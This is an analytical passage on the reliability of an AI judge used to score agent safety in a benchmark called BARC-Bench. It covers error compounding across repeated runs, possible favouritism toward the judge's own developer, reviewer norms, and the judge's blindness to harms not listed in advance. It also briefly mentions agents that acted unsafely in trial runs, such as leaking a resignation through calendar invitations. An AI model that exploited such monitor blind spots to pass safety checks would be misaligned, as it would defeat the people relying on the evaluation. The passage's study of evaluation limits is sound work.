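A small error rate on single runs becomes a larger one when a test requires several safe runs in a row. If a judge wrongly flags 10 per cent of safe runs, and its mistakes are independent, an agent that is safe in all five attempts still has a 41 per cent chance of failing the task, because 1 − 0.9⁵ ≈ 0.41. The judge in BARC-Bench probably does better than this, since some of its disagreements with people must have come from passing runs that people considered unsafe, and it later improved. Still, 90 per cent agreement on single runs doesn't mean that 90 per cent of the verdicts on whole tasks are right.

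A judge may also favour agents from its own developer. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ranked safest in BARC-Bench, where the judge was another OpenAI model. It may have been the safest, and Ye and colleagues found no sign of favouritism when they tested for it on conversation tasks. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 stayed ahead of two rivals whether the judge came from Anthropic, Google or OpenAI. Swapping the judge is easy enough to do routinely.

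Agreement also does not show that the people were right. Li and colleagues say that their reviewers and authors were mostly researchers and engineers in an American workplace, and that other workplaces may have different norms. A judge calibrated on these reviewers will apply their norms to every run, including runs that an employee elsewhere would object to.

When Li and colleagues wrote the original tasks, they looked for ones in which GPT-5.6 Sol acted unsafely in two out of three trial runs. As a judge, the same model also received a description of the harmful actions to look for in each task, which a person noticing a new harm would not have. With that description, it can check thousands of calendar invitations for a leaked resignation, but its agreement with people on listed harms is not evidence that it would notice an unlisted one.
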